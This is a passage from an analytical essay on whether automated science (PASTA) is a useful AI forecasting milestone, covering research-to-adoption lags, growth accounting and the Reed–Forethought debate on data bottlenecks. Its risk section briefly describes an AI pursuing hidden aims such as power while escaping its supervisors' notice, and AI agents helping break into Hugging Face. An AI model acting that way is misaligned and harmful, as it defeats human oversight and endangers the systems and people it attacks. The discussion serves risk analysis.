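Science takes much longer to affect a whole industry. In 1990 the economist James Adams measured the stock of scientific papers relevant to each American manufacturing industry and compared it with the industry's later productivity. The effect appeared after roughly 20 years, perhaps partly because knowledge travels slowly between fields. *The Contribution of Science and Technology to Production* (Adams 2005), a later survey of his work, reports that scientists are 10 to 100 times as likely to cite a given paper from their own field as one from another.

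In medicine, Despina Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues traced 32 well-known treatments back to the first paper or patent that described them. Their 2008 study found a median of 24 years between that first description and the first highly cited study reporting that the treatment worked. The sample includes only successful treatments, and the measured period ends before most patients benefit. Another commonly cited figure for medical research is 17 years. Zoë Morris and colleagues reviewed the evidence in 2011 and found that studies with similar averages had often measured different things.

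The broadest evidence comes from *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010), which covers 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention. Comin and Hobijn seldom knew when a country had first used a technology, so they inferred the date from how its use later grew. Use tends to grow quickly at first and then more slowly, so a country where growth is still slowing sharply probably started later than one where it has already levelled off. For steam and motor ships, whose invention they date to a patent of 1788, this method gives an adoption date of 1813 for the United States and 1959 for Nigeria.

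The 45-year figure is therefore an average across rich and poor countries, and it is weak evidence of how soon an invention becomes useful where it first appears. Comin and Hobijn's 2008 draft gives a mean of 47 years and a median of 35. It excludes about a third of the estimates as implausible or imprecise, including some that put adoption more than ten years before the invention.

| Study | The clock starts at | The clock stops at | Typical lag |
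|---|---|---|---|
| *Tracing the Linkages* | A scientific publication | A clean-energy patent that uses it | 5 years, later 8 |
| Mansfield | An academic finding | A firm's first commercial use | 7 years |
| Adams's 1990 study | Scientific papers | Higher productivity in an industry | 20 years |
| Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues | The first description of a treatment | A highly cited study reporting that it works | 24 years |
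| Comin and Hobijn | An invention | Adoption by the average country | 45 years |
| Devine | The first electric motor in a factory | Motors driving most machinery | 45 years |

These lags overlap, so adding them up would count some years twice.

### How a delay hides an acceleration

Suppose that a field makes ten discoveries a year, each of which eventually leads to one new application. AI then raises the number of discoveries to 100 a year and keeps it there. If the delays follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 20 years, each waiting discovery has the same chance of reaching use in any given year, about 5%. The share of discoveries that reach use within t years is

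1 − e^(−t/20)

This is also the share of the eventual rise in new applications that has appeared t years after the jump.

| Years after the jump | Share of the eventual rise | New applications that year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 10 |
| 5 | 22% | 30 |
| 10 | 39% | 45 |
| 20 | 63% | 67 |
| 40 | 86% | 88 |

Over the first ten years, scientists make 900 more discoveries than they would have without AI, but only about 190 more applications reach the public. Someone who judged AI by its effects on daily life would badly underestimate its effect on scientific discovery.

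Even so, a delay of this kind can't hide a very large acceleration for long. If AI made discovery ten times faster in a field with 10 new applications a year, that number would triple within five years. If AI only doubled the rate of discovery, new applications would rise to about 12 a year, which could easily be chance. So if discovery has become ten times faster and nothing has changed outside the laboratory several years later, the lag is a weak explanation unless the field's delays are distributed in an unusual way.

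The shape of the delay distribution does matter. An exponential distribution lets some discoveries reach use almost at once, which is realistic for a new algorithm but not for a new drug. If the 20-year average delay instead consists of two stages, engineering and then adoption, each with an exponential delay averaging 10 years, only 9% of the eventual rise appears after 5 years, though 59% appears after 20. If every discovery took exactly 20 years, the whole rise would appear at year 20.

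AI could also shorten the delays. If it did all the engineering instantly but didn't speed up adoption, 39% of the rise would appear after 5 years and 86% after 20. Older discoveries would benefit too. With ten discoveries a year and an average wait of 20 years, about 200 are already waiting. Doubling each one's yearly chance of reaching use would immediately raise the number of new applications from 10 a year to 20, with no increase in discoveries. The number would then fall back towards 10 as the backlog shrank. Forecasters who concentrate on discovery tend to miss this benefit.

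### How much growth comes from research

If using knowledge takes much longer than finding it, research may not be the best activity to automate. Erdil and Barnett make a version of this argument in their article for Epoch AI. They accept that a technology used only to automate research would add at least a few percentage points to annual economic growth, but they think the same technology would do more good in ordinary jobs.

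Erdil and Barnett start with American labour productivity, or output per hour of work, which grew by an average of about 1.9% a year between 1988 and 2022. In official statistics, research funded by private firms accounts for about 0.2 points of this. Erdil and Barnett add another 0.2 points for public research, based on a 2023 study by Fieldhouse and Mertens. The total of 0.4 points is about 20% of the growth. Roughly half of the growth came from "capital deepening", or giving workers more and better equipment. The rest came from sources such as better management, practice, and firms learning from one another.

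They then compare research with labour in general. A 1% increase in labour raises American output by about 0.6%, which they think is probably around five times the effect of a 1% increase in research. The country also spends about 20 times as much on labour as on research labour. An AI that could replace workers throughout the economy would therefore have much more work to do than one that could replace only researchers.

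Erdil and Barnett don't expect automated AI research to change this. Better algorithms could let more automated researchers run on the same chips, and those researchers would then improve the algorithms further. But they would also need computing power for experiments, and Erdil and Barnett think a shortage of it would probably end the acceleration. They admit there is no good estimate of how soon that would happen.

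The 20% figure depends on how the accounts treat equipment. Firms buy more machines partly because new technology makes them worth buying. The standard model of long-run growth allows for this extra investment by dividing research's 0.4 points by labour's share, 0.6, which gives about 0.67 points, or 35% of the growth. Some of the growth attributed to management or learning from other firms also comes from the spread of older discoveries. Erdil and Barnett reply to the possibility that the data understate research by arguing that even if research caused all growth not explained by labour and capital, its effect on output would be only about half that of labour. This is a good argument about where to spend one more dollar, but a weaker one about what growth would look like after decades without research.

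Critics have objected that the comparison leaves out much of what people want from science. A cure for cancer that gives a retired woman 15 more years of life benefits her enormously but hardly changes economic output. Research that prevents pollution may add little to measured productivity for many years. This is a fair objection to the headline claim about AI's "value", and it matters a great deal for Amodei's predictions, which are largely about disease. It does not affect the narrower claim about economic growth.

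Critics also argue that AI companies will automate their own research early. These companies understand the work, have records of how people did it, could use AI to save on high salaries, and face little regulation. Failures also matter less in research, since one brilliant idea can make up for many bad ones. The evidence from 2026 mostly supports this argument, as AI has taken over a good deal of the work at Anthropic and OpenAI.

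A further criticism is that economic growth is the wrong measure of strategic importance. A country that automated research on AI, chips and weapons could gain a large advantage over its rivals before its economy had grown much. Anyone worried about the balance of power therefore has reason to watch for automated research, however much it adds to growth.

Epoch's argument is also in tension with the evidence on lags. Broad automation may have the larger eventual effect, but it is more vulnerable to slow adoption because it requires millions of firms to change how they work, whereas automating AI research requires only a few companies to do so. Erdil and Barnett themselves expect broad automation to come in waves over several years or even decades.

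### How much lags vary

Defenders of automated science can point out that 45 years is only an average. Fink and colleagues extended Comin and Hobijn's approach to 31 technologies in 139 countries, and found an average lag of 41 years, with enormous variation:

| Technology | Dated from | Average adoption lag |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical spindles | 1779 | 117 years |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 years |
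| Solar power | 1954 | 56 years |
| Kidney transplants | 1954 | 14 years |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 years |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 years |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 years |

Newer technologies have spread faster. Comin and Hobijn estimate in a draft that the lag between a technology's invention and its adoption by a country is 4.3 years shorter for each decade later the technology was invented, and that this trend began long before computers. It can't continue forever, since the lag would eventually become negative.

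The newest figures also make the improvement look larger than it is. Fink and colleagues date solar power from the first silicon cell at Bell Labs, but they date 4G from its commercial launch in Norway, after years of development. Their 4G data end in 2023, so the longest lag they could record for any country was 14 years. And 4G spread through an industry that already had masts, customers and billing systems.

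A country can also adopt a technology without using it much. Fink and colleagues find that developing economies use the technologies they have adopted about 53% as intensively, on average, as advanced economies do. Mobile networks are an exception, since developing economies use 4G more intensively.

### The COVID-19 vaccines

The mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 are a good example of a short lag. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020. The first volunteers received an mRNA vaccine in March, and Britain authorised one for public use in December, 11 months after the genome was published.

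In 1990 researchers showed that injecting mRNA into a mouse's muscle made the muscle produce the corresponding protein. In 2005 Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman reported how to alter mRNA so that it provoked less of an immune reaction. The mRNA vaccines for COVID-19 came into use in 2020, 30 years after the first discovery and 15 years after the second.

Both ways of counting are useful. The long count includes the years of development that a new scientific method may need before anybody can rely on it, while the short count starts once the method exists and each new vaccine needs much less invention than the first. If AI produces reusable methods, later discoveries may reach patients much faster than earlier ones.

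Much of the speed of vaccine development in 2020 came from money and priority. Governments paid companies to build up production before anybody knew whether the vaccines worked, and regulators examined results as they arrived. This shows that much of the usual delay isn't inevitable. But governments could do this because they were concentrating on one disease. They could hardly do the same for a hundred drugs a year, and a large rise in discovery would make it harder to prioritize any one drug.

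Distributing COVID-19 vaccines took longer than approving them. By the end of 2021, nearly 60% of the world's people had received at least one dose, but fewer than 10% of people in low-income countries had. Even in countries with plenty of vaccine, many people refused it.

### Which delays AI could remove

The strongest reply to the historical evidence is that AI could also do the work of adoption. Electrification had to wait for engineers to learn, one site at a time, how to design a factory around small motors. Once an AI had learned this, it could immediately advise every factory owner in the country. It could also train the workers and, with capable robots, help build the plant. Because skilled people did all of this work in the past, historical lags are a poor guide to how long adoption would take if machines could do it.

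This reply is convincing for delays that consist of work, but only if AI automates more than some milestones require. An AI that proves theorems or chooses drug candidates doesn't necessarily know how to run a production line. Karnofsky's definition of PASTA covers technological advancement as well as science, so it plausibly includes the engineering, but less clearly includes teaching nurses to use a new machine.

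Replacing equipment takes work, but its timing also depends on cost. Suppose an old plant, whose construction is already paid for, can make a part for $10. A new plant could make it for $6, plus $5 to cover construction. At $11 a part, the owner is better off keeping the old plant until it wears out. If AI and robots cut the construction cost to $3 a part, the total falls to $9 and it pays to replace the old plant immediately. Cheap automated construction could therefore remove much of the delay that held back electric factories. A small improvement would still have to wait for the old equipment to wear out. If cars last 15 years and every new one uses the laboratory's better battery, only a third of the cars on the road will have it after five years.

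Trust is harder to speed up, because people often gain it by watching something work for a long time. A bank may not lend money for a power station that uses a new type of battery until some of those batteries have lasted ten years. AI can help with better tests and clearer evidence. Engineers already heat batteries to make them age faster, and an AI might learn to predict their lifetimes from a few months of data. But the bank would need a reason to believe the prediction, and the most convincing reason would be a record of earlier predictions that had come true.

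Practical use also requires consent, which more work may not produce. Patients can refuse a treatment, workers can resist a new system, and voters can reject a power station. AI can help regulators, who consent on the public's behalf, read submissions faster, but they may still say no. AI might persuade some of these people or offer them something they like better. If they still refuse, their refusal reduces the benefit rather than only delaying it. In the example with 100 discoveries a year, if people permanently reject a quarter of the resulting applications, they will never adopt more than 75 a year.

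## Which objections defeat the milestone and which defeat only the forecast

Critics of automated science often argue that it is a bad milestone because something will hold progress back, but whether that follows depends on what the milestone requires. For example, if voters reject a power station that an AI designed, the AI has still met a milestone that only requires it to design one.

### When a bottleneck counts against the milestone

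Karnofsky describes PASTA in two slightly different ways in the same article. He usually says it automates the human activities "needed to speed up" science and technology, which a reader could fairly take to require an actual speed-up. Later he imagines a set of AI systems that can do everything in science and technology "that formerly required a human", a description that doesn't mention speed.

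Suppose the battery laboratory has to charge and discharge each new material for 50 days to see whether it lasts. A study used to take 100 days of human work and 50 days of testing. AI and robots now do all of the human work, including the chemist's and the technician's jobs, in almost no time, so a study takes 50 days and the laboratory is three times as fast as before. If the milestone requires research to go ten times faster, the laboratory doesn't meet it, even though no human work is left to automate.

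Now suppose somebody invents a ten-day test that predicts battery life just as well. Studies become 15 times faster than originally, and the laboratory meets both definitions, although AI does the same jobs as before. A milestone that includes a speed-up therefore depends on how quickly people can test batteries as well as on what AI can do.

If the technician still had to press the pellets, the laboratory would meet neither definition. But a critic who points this out is arguing that the milestone is far off, which is a reason to predict a later date, not to stop using the milestone.

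So the critics need an extra premise, for example that a milestone is worth having only if rapid progress follows. Karnofsky can't easily dismiss that premise, since he chose PASTA because he expected it to transform the world. If slow experiments kept every field at roughly its present pace, PASTA would still be a meaningful description of AI, but he would lose his main reason for forecasting it.

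Benjamin Jones distinguishes capability from speed. He points out that Amodei defines "powerful AI" by what the AI can do, whereas people define "transformative AI" by its effects. He sets the threshold for transformative AI at a tenfold increase in the rate of progress, because the Industrial Revolution raised economic growth to roughly 10 to 20 times its rate before 1700. Whether powerful AI would be transformative is then an empirical question. Karnofsky's defence of PASTA on the Effective Altruism Forum came close to making the answer "yes" by definition.

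### Seven objections and three kinds of claim

The verdicts in this table assume that a capability claim concerns only which tasks AI can do.

| Objection | Against a capability claim | Against a rate claim | Against an impact claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| The milestone is vague | Strong. People who agree on all the facts can disagree about whether AI has passed. | Moderate. Naming a multiple and a baseline year removes most of the problem. | Weak. Anyone can count deaths or incomes without defining automated science. |
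| Fields differ | Strong against one date for all of science, weak against a date for one field. | Strong against a single figure, which depends on how people average the fields. | Moderate. A vaccine has to wait for the slowest field it needs, but a new algorithm may need only one. |
| Experiments are slow | Weak. AI can do all of a biologist's work while the cells take their usual time. | Strong for living things, weak for mathematics. | Moderate. More drugs could succeed even if no trial got shorter. |
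| Science is a social process | Strong only if research has to produce human understanding. | Moderate. Machines can build on results that people haven't absorbed, but shared blind spots could mislead them. | Weak. Patients can benefit from a drug that nobody fully understands. |
| Institutions have limited capacity | Weak. A long queue for referees doesn't change what AI can do. | Moderate. Researchers can work from unreviewed papers, but not without money. | Strong for medicines, which need approval, and weaker for software. |
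| Output isn't progress | Weak, though a pile of papers is poor proof of ability. | Strong if the rate counts papers, weak if it counts important problems solved. | Weak. Better health is a result, not a research output. |
| Adoption is slow | None. Adoption comes after the research. | Weak. Discoveries can multiply before anyone uses them. | Strong on timing, weaker on the eventual size. |

The social objection is the hardest to classify, because it depends on whether research has to produce human understanding. No experiment could settle this, since the two sides agree on what the AI does but not on what "research" should mean.

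An impact claim can also be true when the rate claim is false. An AI that helped doctors make better use of existing treatments could save many lives without speeding up research. But that would do little to support Amodei's predictions about disease, which rely on new discoveries.

### The argument from risk

Defenders of the milestone can concede that every bottleneck is real and still want people to watch for the milestone, because automated research could become dangerous before it becomes very useful.

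Karnofsky gave this reason himself in 2021. He worried that people could use PASTA to develop devastating weapons, such as engineered diseases, and that PASTA could have aims of its own. Developers train an AI by rewarding results, and they can't simply read its aims off the numbers inside it. For example, they might reward a system for advancing technology. Because that often brings control over more electric power, the system might start pursuing electric power instead, and people might not notice until it was very capable. Both dangers could arise before any new drug gets through clinical trials.

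In the economist Charles Jones's version of the argument, weak links delay the benefits of AI but may bring its harms sooner. Getting much more out of a chain of tasks requires strengthening nearly every link, but breaking one can ruin the whole chain, as when the failure of a $25 rubber seal destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986.

The size of this asymmetry depends on how strong the bottlenecks are. Suppose output depends on 20 equally important tasks. If output is the harmonic mean of performance on each task, making one task ten times better raises output by about 5%, while making one ten times worse cuts it by 31%. If output is the ordinary average, the gain is 45% and the loss is 4.5%. So anyone who doubts the benefits of AI because bottlenecks are severe should also expect more damage when one task is done badly.

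Software is the most worrying case. In slides for his talk in May, Jones calculates that unlimited free software would make Americans only about 2% richer, because software is about 2% of the economy. But an AI that good at software could also break into an electricity grid or erase the balances at a bank.

Jones used to be more hopeful. Princeton BCF (2026), a finance centre, suggests in its summary of his February talk that the 75-year delay in explosive growth might give humanity time to deal with AI's existential risks. By June, in a podcast transcript published by McDowell (2026), he said he was probably more worried than a year earlier. He had realised that the delay applied to the benefits but not necessarily the dangers, and the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had reinforced his concern.

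The argument is convincing for cyberattacks but less so for other harms, because harmful projects have weak links too. A terrorist who wanted to release a new virus might need a laboratory to make and test it, as Jones acknowledges, and cells don't grow any faster for terrorists. People can also add spare links. If an attack has a 10% chance of disabling a bank's records and an independent 10% chance of disabling the backup, it has only a 1% chance of disabling both. (Two copies of the same software, however, may well share the same flaw.)

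The argument is also a reason not to wait for PASTA. Breaking one link may take only one skill. In July 2026, when people still chose most of the questions in the natural sciences, AI agents in an OpenAI test helped break into Hugging Face. Anyone worried mainly about misuse should therefore watch for specific dangerous abilities, which may arrive long before AI can do everything that scientists do.

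PASTA is more relevant to the danger that AI systems will pursue their own aims and outmatch the people supervising them. The automation of AI research may matter most to that danger, because a company could use its AI to build better AI without anyone outside the company adopting the technology. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* warns that progress could speed up this way before most of the world knew about it, and that economic and military power could concentrate in a few companies or countries.

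Jones also estimates how much would be worth spending to avoid such a catastrophe. He values a life at $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year of American output per head. Spread over two decades, that is about 5% of output a year. He admits this leaves out whether the spending would work. If it removed only a tenth of the risk, the spending would be worth about 0.5% of output a year, which is still more than the $100 billion a year he thinks is easy to justify. The calculation does not estimate how likely the catastrophe is, but it explains why a forecaster might care about a milestone that has only a small chance of leading to one.

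### Whether automated AI research unlocks everything else

Bayesian Investor, who expects much faster growth than Charles Jones does, thinks the two disagree about weak links mainly because they disagree about how general AI's abilities will be. If AI that can do AI research soon learns to do everything else, the weak links will disappear quickly. Two essays from 2026 take opposite sides on this.

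*The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) argues that automating AI research won't rapidly produce AI that is superhuman in other fields. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. Reed expects an AI that improves itself inside a data centre to keep raising its test scores without getting much better at the jobs the tests represent.

Reed starts from the claim that AI gets good at what it can practise. Companies now build practice problems for their models, and one supplier says an engineer spends about a week building each set to fix a single observed failure. For most jobs, the internet contains writing about the work but no record of anybody doing it. Programming is an exception, because the code programmers leave behind is the work itself. Reed compares training AI for most other jobs to training a chess program on commentary instead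 of games.

The usual reply is that better AI will learn from much less data, but Reed argues that this doesn't help if the relevant data don't exist. Simulations wouldn't provide them, because an AI can't tell whether it is improving at a job unless it knows what counts as success. Even in programming, software maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a well-known coding test. Some facts also don't exist until people act, such as whether customers will buy a new product. Reed concludes that AI companies will have to deploy their models throughout the economy, which is slow and expensive.

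The research group Forethought makes the opposing case in *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026). The paper distinguishes a trained network from the method that trained it. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but the program AlphaZero learned both games by the same method. Forethought expects automated AI researchers to discover a method that can learn a job from as little experience as a person needs, or less. They could develop it on some digital tasks, test it on very different ones, and then use it for real work.

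Forethought calculates that if 1,000 people in each job recorded their screens and wore head cameras, AI would have about 300 years' worth of experience in each job within four months. Companies might refuse to share such recordings with an AI developer that also serves their competitors, but Forethought thinks many would agree if the AI trained on their data worked only for them. Forethought guesses that in competitive industries AI would learn to do most work within a year of the explosion in AI research.

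Forethought also accepts that a shortage of data would slow the explosion itself. AI learned today's techniques from millions of explanations and examples written by people, but there won't be any for the techniques it invents. It also can't learn to do better-than-human work by copying humans. But Forethought expects these handicaps to slow every stage by about the same proportion. If three successive improvements would have taken 12, 6 and 3 months, and each now takes 50% longer, they take 18, 9 and 4.5 months, so progress still accelerates.

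That conclusion depends on the handicap staying constant. If the first improvement took 1.5 times as long as it otherwise would have, the next 3 times and the last 6 times, each would take 18 months and progress would not accelerate. Forethought reasonably argues that the handicap would stay constant because every new technique arrives without a human literature, but it has no measurements to support this.

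Forethought concedes that data shortages might significantly delay the automation of AI research. It also thinks a shortage of computing power could very plausibly prevent an intelligence explosion, and treats this as a separate problem.

Reed and Forethought agree that AI will need data from real work, and disagree mainly about how much it will need and how long collecting it will take. Much of Reed's evidence is about today's trained models, so Forethought's distinction answers part of it. Reed describes preparing for weeks for a complicated board game and then losing badly, but someone with a talent for board games might get good at it after only a few games, which is roughly what Forethought expects of future AI. But nobody has yet demonstrated a method that learns this quickly, and companies that had one would have little need to pay engineers to fix failures one at a time.

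Under Forethought's proposal, recordings of biologists could teach an AI to do a biologist's job, but they wouldn't contain the results of experiments that nobody has run. So even if Forethought is right about learning, its argument gives much stronger support to a claim about what AI can do in biology than to one about how fast biology will advance.

Reed goes too far in the other direction. An AI would need real experiments to make progress in biology, but it could get them from a few hundred automated laboratories without first having to work in every shop and school in the country.

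*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* attributes the wider disagreement among experts to a lack of strong evidence. Researchers could follow Forethought's own suggestion by developing a learning method on coding and mathematics, then measuring how much practice it needs to master unfamiliar accounting software. If it needed no more than a person does, Reed's case would be much weaker. A new laboratory procedure would be an even better test for automated science.

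### Repairs to the milestone

The simplest fix is to use Karnofsky's later wording and drop the reference to speed. This removes the ambiguity that slow trials create, but the milestone then no longer implies that science will go faster.

Forethought proposes a milestone for AI research that it calls "AI-human parity". A company reaches it when its AIs working alone would make roughly as much research progress as its human researchers working without any AI developed after 2020. Fixing the year is an improvement because better models no longer strengthen the human side of the comparison. But the definition leaves out every field except AI research. A company is also unlikely to run the comparison, since all its human researchers would have to stop work, so outsiders would have to rely on estimates.

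Forecasters could instead define the milestone by its results, as Benjamin Jones does with his tenfold increase. This loses most of the advance warning, because nobody can confirm that progress has become ten times faster until it has happened. Jones also suggests a lower bar, "economically meaningful AI", which makes progress perhaps 1.2 or 1.5 times as fast. That speedup could transform living standards over a century or more, but it would be very hard to detect over a few years.

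Charles Jones's "business as usual" scenario shows how badly a milestone based on growth could mislead. American income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, despite the arrival of electricity, engines and computers. Jones suggests that each of these may have kept growth from slowing as older technologies ran out of easy improvements. If growth would fall to 1% without AI and AI keeps it at 2%, growth is twice what it would have been, but a forecaster who compared the new rate with the old one would see no effect.

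Benjamin Jones proposes the most informative repair, which is to measure three things in each field: the share of tasks that are automated, how productive machines are at those tasks, and how strong the bottlenecks are. Researchers would first choose an outcome, such as a new drug for a particular cancer, and list the tasks it requires. They would then compare how well AI and people do each task and at what cost. To estimate the strength of the bottlenecks, they would run experiments, which Jones suggests doing with benchmarks such as PaperBench. When he wrote in 2025, the best AI could do 21% of PaperBench's tasks.

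This would also correct a common fault in AI benchmarks, which usually report an ordinary average. Suppose an AI scores 100% on nine tasks and 10% on a tenth. Its average is 91%, which sounds close to full automation. The harmonic mean, which Jones would use where bottlenecks are strong, is only 53%. If the project fails whenever any one task fails, the AI succeeds 10% of the time.

Jones's proposal gives up the single date that made PASTA attractive. It also requires a great deal of work in every field, including testing both people and machines and compiling a list of tasks that experts can agree on. His model measures progress per dollar, so a forecaster would have to measure separately how long experiments take. In the battery laboratory with the 50-day test, for example, a study still takes 50 days even though all the human work is automated.
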